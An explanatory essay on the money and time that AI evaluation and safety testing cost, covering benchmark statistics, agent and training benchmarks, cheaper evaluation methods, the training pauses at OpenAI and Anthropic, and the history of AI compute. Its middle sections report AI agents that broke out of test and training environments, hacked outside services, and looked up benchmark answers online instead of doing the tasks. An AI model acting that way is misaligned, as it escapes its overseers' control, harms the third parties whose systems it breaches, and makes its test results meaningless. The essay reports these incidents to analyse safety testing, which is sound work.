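A strict test with one run misses nearly all the real gains, and most of the changes it accepts are useless. A 1-point gain can pass only if luck makes it look like more than 4 points, so the team will also overestimate any gain it finds.

Scientific standards of proof may not suit a developer, though. If the team simply keeps whichever version scores higher, it gets almost half the improvement of the careful method with a thirty-sixth of the runs. With the 7,200 runs the careful method needs, it could test 3,600 changes this way and gain far more, provided it had that many equally good ideas. But it would also keep about 1,440 changes that do nothing, and some of them might interact badly with later changes.

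Noise matters less if progress comes mainly from large improvements, since one run of each version is enough to detect a 10-point gain. Gundlach and colleagues find that two changes account for most of the progress they can explain. But one of them, the corrected scaling law, made almost no difference in small models, so noise could easily have hidden its effect there.

Teams can also test several small changes together. Testing ten changes separately takes 720 runs if each adds 1 point. If the gains add up, two runs can detect the combined 10-point gain. But the combination would also pass if one of the changes were harmful. To find that change, the team would have to remove the changes one at a time, and each removal is another 1-point test that takes 36 runs per version.

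## What a benchmark run costs and how far the bill can be cut

The price of a single run depends mostly on what the model has to do, and repeating the test multiplies that price. Answering a question costs a fraction of a cent. When an agent uses tools to do a task, one attempt can cost from a few cents to tens of dollars. If the task includes training a model, it also occupies a GPU for hours.

### Questions, agent tasks and training runs

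*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), tested 30 models on 42 sets of questions and exercises, using 17.4 million queries. Access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took about 19,500 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the total was about $87,000, or half a cent per query. According to Hugging Face, the commercial models cost between $85 and $10,926 each to test.

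Getting the tests to work probably took more computing than the final run. Together AI, whose machines ran the open models, reports in *Benchmarking language models using the Together Research Computer* that all tests and tuning took over 60,000 GPU-hours, three times what Liang and colleagues count.

Question sets have stayed in this price range. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical successor with 35 benchmarks, estimates that testing nine models costs at most $11,739, or about $1,300 each.

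Evaluating agents costs far more per item. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, where each rollout is a complete attempt by an agent at one task. That is $1.84 per rollout, about 370 times HELM's price per query. Much of the gap is due to length, since the average rollout used about 115,000 tokens and the average HELM query used about 700.

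Rollouts use so many tokens partly because an agent usually rereads the record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an agent that takes 40 steps reads 820,000 tokens in total, and one that takes 80 steps reads 3.2 million. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the reading. (Many providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already read, which softens this.)

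The cost of a run varies enormously even within one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a median cost of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 for a run on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32. Higher spending often didn't improve results. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored two points lower than another that cost $171. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

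Some of the money is wasted. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of a set of customer service tests they had paid for, after discovering that the scaffold's built-in examples included actual test tasks. Environment errors also waste money. According to the original paper, they occurred in roughly 40% of failed tasks, not 40% of all runs as Hugging Face states.

The third type of benchmark includes model training. Hugging Face prices the computing time at $2.50 per hour for an H100 chip and $1.50 for an A10, which is older and smaller. MLE-Bench's 1,800 A10-hours come to $2,700, and the tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview model add about $2,800. In PaperBench, also from OpenAI, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. The agent's tokens cost about $8,000, and grading the work with a second model costs $1,320. A stronger grader would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as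 much as the agent's tokens.

The Well is a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets for testing new network designs. Each design is trained on every dataset at five different learning rates, for a total of 80 training runs. Each run takes 12 hours on one H100, so testing a design takes 960 H100-hours.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (questions) | One commercial model, 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
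| MedHELM (questions) | One model, 35 benchmarks | about $1,300 |
| GAIA (agent tasks) | One agent, 165 tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| The Well (training) | One network design, 80 training runs | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench (training) | One agent, 75 competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (training) | One agent, 20 papers | about $9,500 |

The agent prices are mostly from 2025, but newer models aren't clearly cheaper to test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices collected in June 2026 for three frontier models in one scaffold. A single pass over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935. Across five benchmarks, the cost ranged from $64 to $2,270.

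### Why the bill rises while ability gets cheaper

One might expect the problem to solve itself, since the price of AI falls so quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

log(cost of the run) = a + b × performance + c × time

where c measures how fast the cost changes for a fixed level of performance. Among models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

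The cost of matching an existing score can fall while the cost of setting a record rises, because record scores take more tokens. In one of their examples, the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much computation, so the record costs ten times as much as before. If testing today's best model costs $1,000 and these trends continue, a model that matches it next year will cost $100 to $200 to test, and next year's best model will cost $3,000 to $18,000.

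The upward trend is the less certain of the two because it depends on a few record-holders for each benchmark. Across all models, the average cost of a SWE-bench Verified run stayed roughly flat. Only testers who need results for the newest models face the steep increase. Developers need those results, and Gundlach and colleagues expect developers' research to slow if evaluation becomes much more expensive, partly because reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of rollouts.

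In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures because they count all the tokens a benchmark run uses, instead of the price per token, and leave out the earliest period, when prices may have fallen fastest. Cottier thinks thorough and timely testing of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Abilities that are expensive to discover soon become cheap enough for everyone to use, so testers who don't spend that money will have little warning.

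### Small budgets understate what an agent can do

Testers partly control the cost of a run by limiting how many tokens, steps or hours an agent may use. Until recently, low limits did little harm, because most agents got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them.

That changed in late 2025, at least for cyber-security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks remained unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The average success rate followed a simple rule:

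success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5 points. The next 5 points would take a total of 100 million tokens, and the 5 after that 200 million.

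A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. AISI here defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

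Low token limits also distort comparisons, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget. A test with a low limit can therefore understate both how good a new version is and how much it has improved.

Larger budgets don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their result may not conflict with AISI's, because they tested older models and changed how much a model thinks, while AISI changed how long a model could keep working.

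A single long run is still cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. But 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $10,000 per model. Longer tasks would cost much more, because AISI expects an agent to need billions of tokens for work that takes a human a week. If the $60 run used its full 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200. Fifty billion-token tasks, with eight attempts at each, would cost $480,000.

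Irregular suggests choosing the limit with

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

With a very low token limit, almost every attempt fails and each success is expensive. As the limit rises, the cost per success falls until the extra tokens go mostly to agents that are stuck. The limit with the lowest cost per success suits a tester who wants to know whether an agent is worth using, or whether an attacker could afford to use it. A tester who wants to know the most an agent can do may need a higher limit, because the success rate can keep rising after the cost per success starts to rise.

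### Writing harder tasks

A bigger budget reveals more only if the benchmark has tasks hard enough to need it. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wanted tasks in which an agent has to invent a method and test it. They started with 1,387 recent papers, used a language model and simple filters to reduce them to 90, and chose five by hand. For each paper, they removed the method and any hints of it from the published code. They also checked that restoring the method gave roughly the published results. They say that writing reliable graders is the main obstacle to adding more tasks.

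Hugging Face estimates that running an agent three times on all five tasks costs $540 to $1,260. Creating the tasks costs more. A benchmark's developers pay for that once, and everyone who uses the benchmark benefits, but tasks become less useful over time, for example when agents can find the answers online. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents looked up the answers this way instead of doing the task.

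Collecting human scores for comparison adds another cost. RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, includes 71 attempts by human experts. Each attempt took up to eight hours, for a total of at most 568 hours, which would cost about $57,000 at $100 an hour. The GPU time for one pass by an agent costs $140 to $840.

The cost of human work rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. If three experts each spend one hour on each of 50 tasks, the total is 150 hours. If each task takes 40 hours instead, the total is 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

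METR, the research organisation that made RE-Bench, is running short of long tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, testers need some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't fix this, because the best models already complete most of them.

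AISI has had a similar problem. In a post quoted by METR, AISI says that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI's 14-hour estimate is presumably rough for the same reason. A low token limit can keep an easy benchmark useful for ranking models, but only by holding their scores below what they could reach with more tokens.

Testers could learn more from each task by recording how well the agent did instead of whether it passed. They could then look up how long a person takes to do equally well. METR considers this much more statistically efficient, but it requires human scores at many time limits. Watching one person work for a week may not provide those scores, because someone with a week to finish will plan differently from someone with a day.

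### Asking fewer questions

Question sets are much easier to shrink. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A question reveals most about ability when the chance p of a correct answer is close to 50%, because the information it provides is proportional to p × (1 − p). A question that a model gets right 95% of the time provides only a fifth as much.

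tinyBenchmarks uses this theory to replace the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100. Results from earlier models show which questions behave alike, so a small selection can represent the rest. A new model answers the 100 questions, and the method estimates its score on the full set. According to Hugging Face, the estimate is off by about 2%.

Most of the 140-fold saving comes from accepting a less precise score, and the rest comes from choosing the questions carefully. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, 100 random questions give its score with a typical error of about 4.6 points. Choosing the questions well roughly halves that error.

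That is good enough to rank models that differ by 10 or 20 points, but not to test a small change. By the formula for paired comparisons, two models that answer the same 14,000 questions must differ by about 1.1 points for the comparison to be reliable. With 100 ordinary questions, they must differ by about 13 points. Item response theory would lower that 13-point threshold, but not enough to detect a 1-point gain.

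Hugging Face reports that researchers cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. Flash-HELM therefore saves money by giving every model a small test first and spending more only on those near the top. Suppose there are 30 models, the small test costs 1% of the full one, and the best three then take the full test. The total cost is 3.3 full tests instead of 30, a ninefold saving. To save a hundredfold, the testers would have to shrink the final round too.

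Flash-HELM measures the lowest-ranked models less precisely, but few people need that precision. It also doesn't test a good model further if it does badly in the first round. This hardly matters for a public leaderboard, but a developer that screens its own changes this way can discard a good one, as it can when testing on a small model.

### Shortening tests of agents

These methods save much less on agent benchmarks, partly because those benchmarks are already small. Cutting 14,000 questions by a factor of 100 leaves 140, but a benchmark with 50 tasks can't be cut that far. Success on one agent task is also a poor predictor of success on another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across eight benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect match. And because the scaffold affects which tasks an agent can do, a selection of tasks that works for one scaffold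 may not work for another.

Ndzomga's own method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If every agent passes a task, or every agent fails it, the task doesn't help to rank them. Dropping the rest removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if the remaining tasks have average costs. (Hugging Face rounds this up to 2 to 3.5 times.)

The smaller test mostly preserves the ranking of agents but not their scores. When Ndzomga tried to predict results for agents in an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but it predicted scores much less accurately than it did for familiar scaffolds. The filter also needs enough tasks of middling difficulty, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four.

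The filter's worst weakness is that it drops tasks no earlier agent could solve, because their pass rate is 0%. A frontier system's new ability might show up first on one of those tasks. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark when a major jump in capability occurs, but testers may not notice the jump without it.

EarlyEval shortens each attempt instead. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that made its only change to the code at step 23 of 45 and spent the rest of the run on further checks. Their program learns from past runs which behaviour leads to success and which leads to failure, such as repeating the same edit and getting the same error. At each step it estimates the chance of either outcome, and once one estimate passes a threshold, it stops the agent and records the predicted result.

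On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, the program stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of their results correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the tokens the agents read. The saving in tokens is larger because the record an agent rereads is longest at the end of a run. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average. With a threshold of 75%, the program saved 63% of the steps, but scores changed by 4.1 points.

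Across three benchmarks, the settings that Shi and colleagues recommend save 13% to 26% of the steps. The program saves less with scaffolds that weren't in its training data, and training it takes many past runs (they used more than 21,000). Those runs came from older agents. If those agents rarely recovered after a long struggle, the program may stop a newer agent that would have recovered, and AISI's results suggest that newer models solve some tasks very late.

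A team could combine both methods, keeping only middling tasks and saving 26% of the steps. If the two savings are independent, a test would be 2.4 to 4.5 times cheaper. AISI's larger budgets would add several times more to the cost than the two methods save.

Tests that include training are the hardest to shrink. Judging a network design on The Well requires training it. Using fewer datasets or shorter runs saves money, but the result covers fewer problems or a less fully trained model. OpenAI offers a version of PaperBench that grades only the agent's code, without running it. This version costs less than half as much, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results. Where researchers can list every candidate in advance, they can train them all once and publish the results as a table, as NAS-Bench-101 did, though the table doesn't help with a design that nobody has thought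 of yet.

### Sharing results

Evaluators can save money by reusing results that someone else has already paid for. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist all paying to run the same models on the same benchmarks because each published only a final score. Hugging Face supports Every Eval Ever, a common format for storing complete results.

Detailed records can be useful long after a test. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs, and both Ndzomga and Hardy and colleagues used data from the project in their own studies. Hugging Face thinks using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems optimistic, since using every result twice would halve the bill, and Ndzomga's filter alone does about the same.

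Old results can also be hard to compare with new ones. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the software that grades agents changes every few weeks, so two scores in the same leaderboard column may come from different versions. After one legitimate correction to a customer service benchmark, a model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Model providers also sometimes change a model without changing its name. Still, because the records were public, the paper found four errors without running any agents.

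Somebody also has to keep a shared resource running. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Shared results can't help a developer judge a version it has just made, because nobody else has tested it.

### Who can afford the bill

All these sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The $40,000 spent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is less than 0.01% of the roughly $500 million that GPT-4.5's final training run cost. Hugging Face concedes that evaluation still looks negligible for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Even the millions of dollars a year that Cottier expects would be a minor expense for a large developer.

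Universities, public institutes and other outside testers have much smaller budgets. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench costs over $150,000. Hardy and colleagues note that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing from the public data because testing agents is so expensive. Some outsiders depend on the companies they are testing. OpenAI, for example, gave Kapoor and colleagues free credits to evaluate its models. If outsiders can't pay for reliable tests, the public has to rely on what developers report about their own products.

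Evaluation costs add up when developers repeat a test for every version of a model. Pythia, a family of small research models, has 2,464 saved versions, and Hugging Face cites a warning that evaluating so many could cost more than training them. Frontier models are much more expensive to train, so evaluation is a smaller share of their cost. The leaderboard's full set of tests costs $40,000 for nine models, or about $4,400 per model. A developer that ran it eight times on each of 1,000 versions a year would spend about $36 million, or 0.7% of OpenAI's estimated $5 billion research computing budget for 2024.

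The same programme would cost about $360 million, or 7% of that budget, with ten times as many tokens per attempt, and $1.8 billion, or 36%, with 50 times as many. Developers don't pay retail prices for their own models, so the chips could cost them several times less, though chips that are running tests can't serve customers.

A sensible developer would run a cheap test on every version and save the long, expensive runs for the few that did best. But a version whose only advantage is in long tasks would fail the cheap test.

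## The time that safety testing takes

A developer that can pay for any test still has to wait for the result. What people often call a delay for safety testing can be any of three kinds of wait. Measurement time is how long the tests take to run and analyse. Access time is how long testers wait because they can't use the model yet, or can use it only slowly. A hold is time when the developer could go ahead but chooses not to, for example while it improves its security.

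Strictly speaking, only measurement time and access time are delays caused by evaluation. One way to check whether evaluation caused a particular delay is to ask whether the delay would disappear if every test were instant and free. A developer waiting for engineers to secure its data centre would still have to wait, so evaluation did not cause that delay.

### Days instead of weeks

Testing periods were shrinking well before 2026. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts can be true, since automation speeds up existing tests but doesn't help much in finding abilities nobody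 has thought to look for.

By July 2026 some outside testers were getting days where they had previously had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. The cap sets a minimum time for any test:

shortest testing time = tokens the test needs ÷ tokens allowed per minute

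A test of 100 agent tasks with ten attempts at each would need roughly 8 billion tokens if each attempt used the average number AISI reported for long cyber-security runs. At a cap of a million tokens a minute, it would take nearly six days. If four testers shared that cap equally, each would need about 23 days to run the test, and would finish only 300 of the 1,000 attempts in a week.

Making fewer attempts matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 500. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of seeing it at least once, but the chance falls to 45% with 300 attempts.

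A higher cap would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with very long tasks. If an agent needs two weeks for a task, it can't finish in a one-week testing period, however many copies the testers run. Testers with little time therefore have to use short tasks, where a new model's gains show up least.

They also need tests that are hard enough. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular security benchmark, built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test. Canal would also be bidding against governments that want the flaws for other purposes.

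Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Outside testing doesn't delay a release if the developer sets the date first and gives testers only the time that remains, but the public then learns less about the model.

### When the test itself is dangerous

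Testers check whether an agent could carry out a cyber-attack by giving it practice targets to break into. This is safe only if the agent can't reach real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins during their own tests, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

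These tests are harder to run safely on more capable models. Testers need more realistic targets to challenge such models, and the models are better at getting past whatever separates the targets from the outside world.

Containment has become a large engineering job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricting what a model can do on its machine, isolating that machine from the underlying hardware, and cutting the cluster off from the internet. The containment then needs its own evaluation, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out.

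Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If all of a developer's experiments had that overhead, the same chips would complete about 17% fewer of them in the same time.

Investigating past incidents also takes time. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs to find its three break-ins. At a minute per run, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them all, so a review on that scale probably depends on software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

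Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and resumed them later. During a halt like that, extra money and chips can't speed up the results.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A more conclusive test might have shown that some of the precautions were unnecessary, or that they were overdue.

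Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company trained and evaluated smaller models in the meantime to check their behaviour and test its safeguards.

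The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, teams of agents searched the company's systems for ways out, and engineers fixed the flaws the agents found.

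These pauses were partly holds and partly time spent on measurement. Instant tests would have shortened the search for escape routes and the wait for evidence from smaller models before the largest run could start, but not the rebuilding of OpenAI's research systems.

According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI shifted resources as well as time towards safety work. Chips used for safety research can't run capability experiments, so a shift like this slows capability research for as long as it lasts, even after training resumes.

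### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about Anthropic's schedule in full.

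Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks and plans to wait longer if its safety improvements aren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Almost all of this delay is a hold rather than testing time, because faster tests wouldn't have made the weights any safer. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

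Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during the wait, and its researchers get time to study how the model behaves. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

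Researchers can keep using the old model while the new one is tested, so the delay to their work depends on how much faster the new model would make them. If it would make them 10% faster, a 14-day wait delays their work by a little over one day, and a 90-day wait delays it by about eight. If it would double their speed, the delays are 7 days and 45 days.

So the rule slows research only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, but much more once AI does most of the work. In the extreme case, where each model builds the next one without people, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year and a 14-day wait to about 26, even if training took no time.

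### What a hold does to research

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. More progress also happens in six weeks than it used to, since METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

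But postponing a final training run doesn't stop other experiments. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's small-scale research is continuing. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs made up about a tenth of spending on research computing, and the chips set aside for a postponed run can do other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

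The company gets full-size results six weeks later and loses six weeks of help from the new model. Moving more than 100 people may slow capability research more than the delay does, because they might not move back in January.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter but probably disrupted everyday research more. Researchers couldn't use the company's best models for 11 days, so they lost their strongest assistants as well as their training runs.

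### Whether testing should set the pace

If a test is a safeguard, slowing development may be part of its purpose. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist has also argued that no company should keep scaling at full speed. OpenAI accepts that its new safety requirements slow its releases. On this view, a developer that learns to test twice as fast should use the time saved to test more thoroughly.

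Competition, however, gives companies a reason to keep voluntary holds short and to give outside testers only the days left before a release, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. In August, when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

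Outsiders also can't easily check whether a hold is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, and it released two new models on 9 November. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

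Even a thorough safety test does not constrain a developer that can ignore the result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that the major developers already test their models before release, and doubts that requiring this would have much force. Amodei's proposed law tries to address this by letting regulators block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

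Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that outside testing has rarely limited the pace of research, since testing periods shrank while models became harder to test. Incidents had a clearer effect, as both of OpenAI's training pauses came after models accessed systems they weren't supposed to. Anthropic's delay is an exception if Amodei's account of it is right. OpenAI's decision to hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a partial exception because it followed concerns among its own researchers about unauthorised behaviour.

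### Testing during training

Some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The September incident at OpenAI, in which the model escaped from a training environment, supports his argument.

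OpenAI now requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

The effect of safety testing on the schedule depends on whether training stops for each test. If a training run takes 100 days and a round of tests takes three, each round that stops training makes the run three days longer.

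| When the developer tests | Days added if every test passes | Longest a dangerous model could train before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 3 | 100 days |
| Every ten days, while training continues | 3 | 13 days |
| Every ten days, with training stopped | 30 | 10 days |

Testing alongside training gives most of the benefit without delaying the release, though it takes ten times as much testing. Stopping training for each round of tests adds another 27 days and shortens the worst case by only three days. GPT-4.5's final run cost roughly $4 million a day, so chips that sat idle for those 27 days would cost over $100 million. A developer could do better by testing every five days without stopping, which would reduce the worst case to eight days.

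Testing a model during training works only if the tests are short. If a round of tests takes 30 days and developers start one every ten days without pausing training, a problem could go undetected for up to 40 days. Pausing training for each of ten rounds would add 300 days to the schedule. Developers would therefore use quick tests during training and leave the long ones for the end. They would need the final tests anyway, because a half-trained model lacks some of the finished model's abilities and post-training changes how it behaves.

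Independent evaluators would need far more access than they get now. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let them work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the evaluators aren't getting all of that access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. A model in training is among the most valuable of those secrets, so evaluators may find it harder to get access during training than just before a release.

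## Cheap and expensive trials in the history of AI research

If the cost of trials limits the pace of research, research should speed up when trials become much cheaper. Trials in AI have become cheaper several times, once by a factor of thousands. The pace of research after each drop in cost is some evidence for or against the claim, although other things usually changed as well.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

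In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at about the same pace as the computers its researchers can get. By his figures, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

As computer prices fell, AI groups bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1960s a computer with a good fraction of 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars. A 1-MIPS machine cost about $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 by 1990. More researchers had their own computers and no longer waited for a turn on a shared one, but they couldn't run much larger programs than before.

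A trial on a 1-MIPS machine became over a thousand times cheaper during those thirty years, but Moravec thinks the field made little progress. If he is right, this weakens the claim that cheaper trials bring faster progress. By his account, progress came from the ability to run bigger programs.

That came after 1990, when the power available to each program began to double every year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to read print and transcribe speech, and robots drove cross-country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years.

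Moravec uses chess as something like a control group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines because the matches were good advertising, while the rest of AI worked with 1 MIPS. Chess programs improved steadily, from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. The number of move sequences a program could examine grew ten-million-fold over the same period. But Moravec also credits stored openings and endings, careful tuning of how programs score a position, and a few good ideas found by trial and error. Chess programmers also had the advantage that every game ends in an undisputed result.

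Moravec's figures also can't show whether faster computers helped by shortening trials or by making programs fast enough to use. Some programs that could pick out objects in a cluttered scene took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. At that speed, a researcher could test a thousand times as many changes in the same time, and a robot could use the program.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected to Moravec's choice of examples. He said that progress had followed computing power in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected computing power to be the limit. They had picked problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and faster computers might not help with those. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant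 mistake by trying to copy conscious reasoning, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge.

Hanson also pointed out that some AI laboratories owned a parallel supercomputer, the Connection Machine, before 1990. Moravec tried to run a robot program on one with 4,096 processors in 1992, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer.

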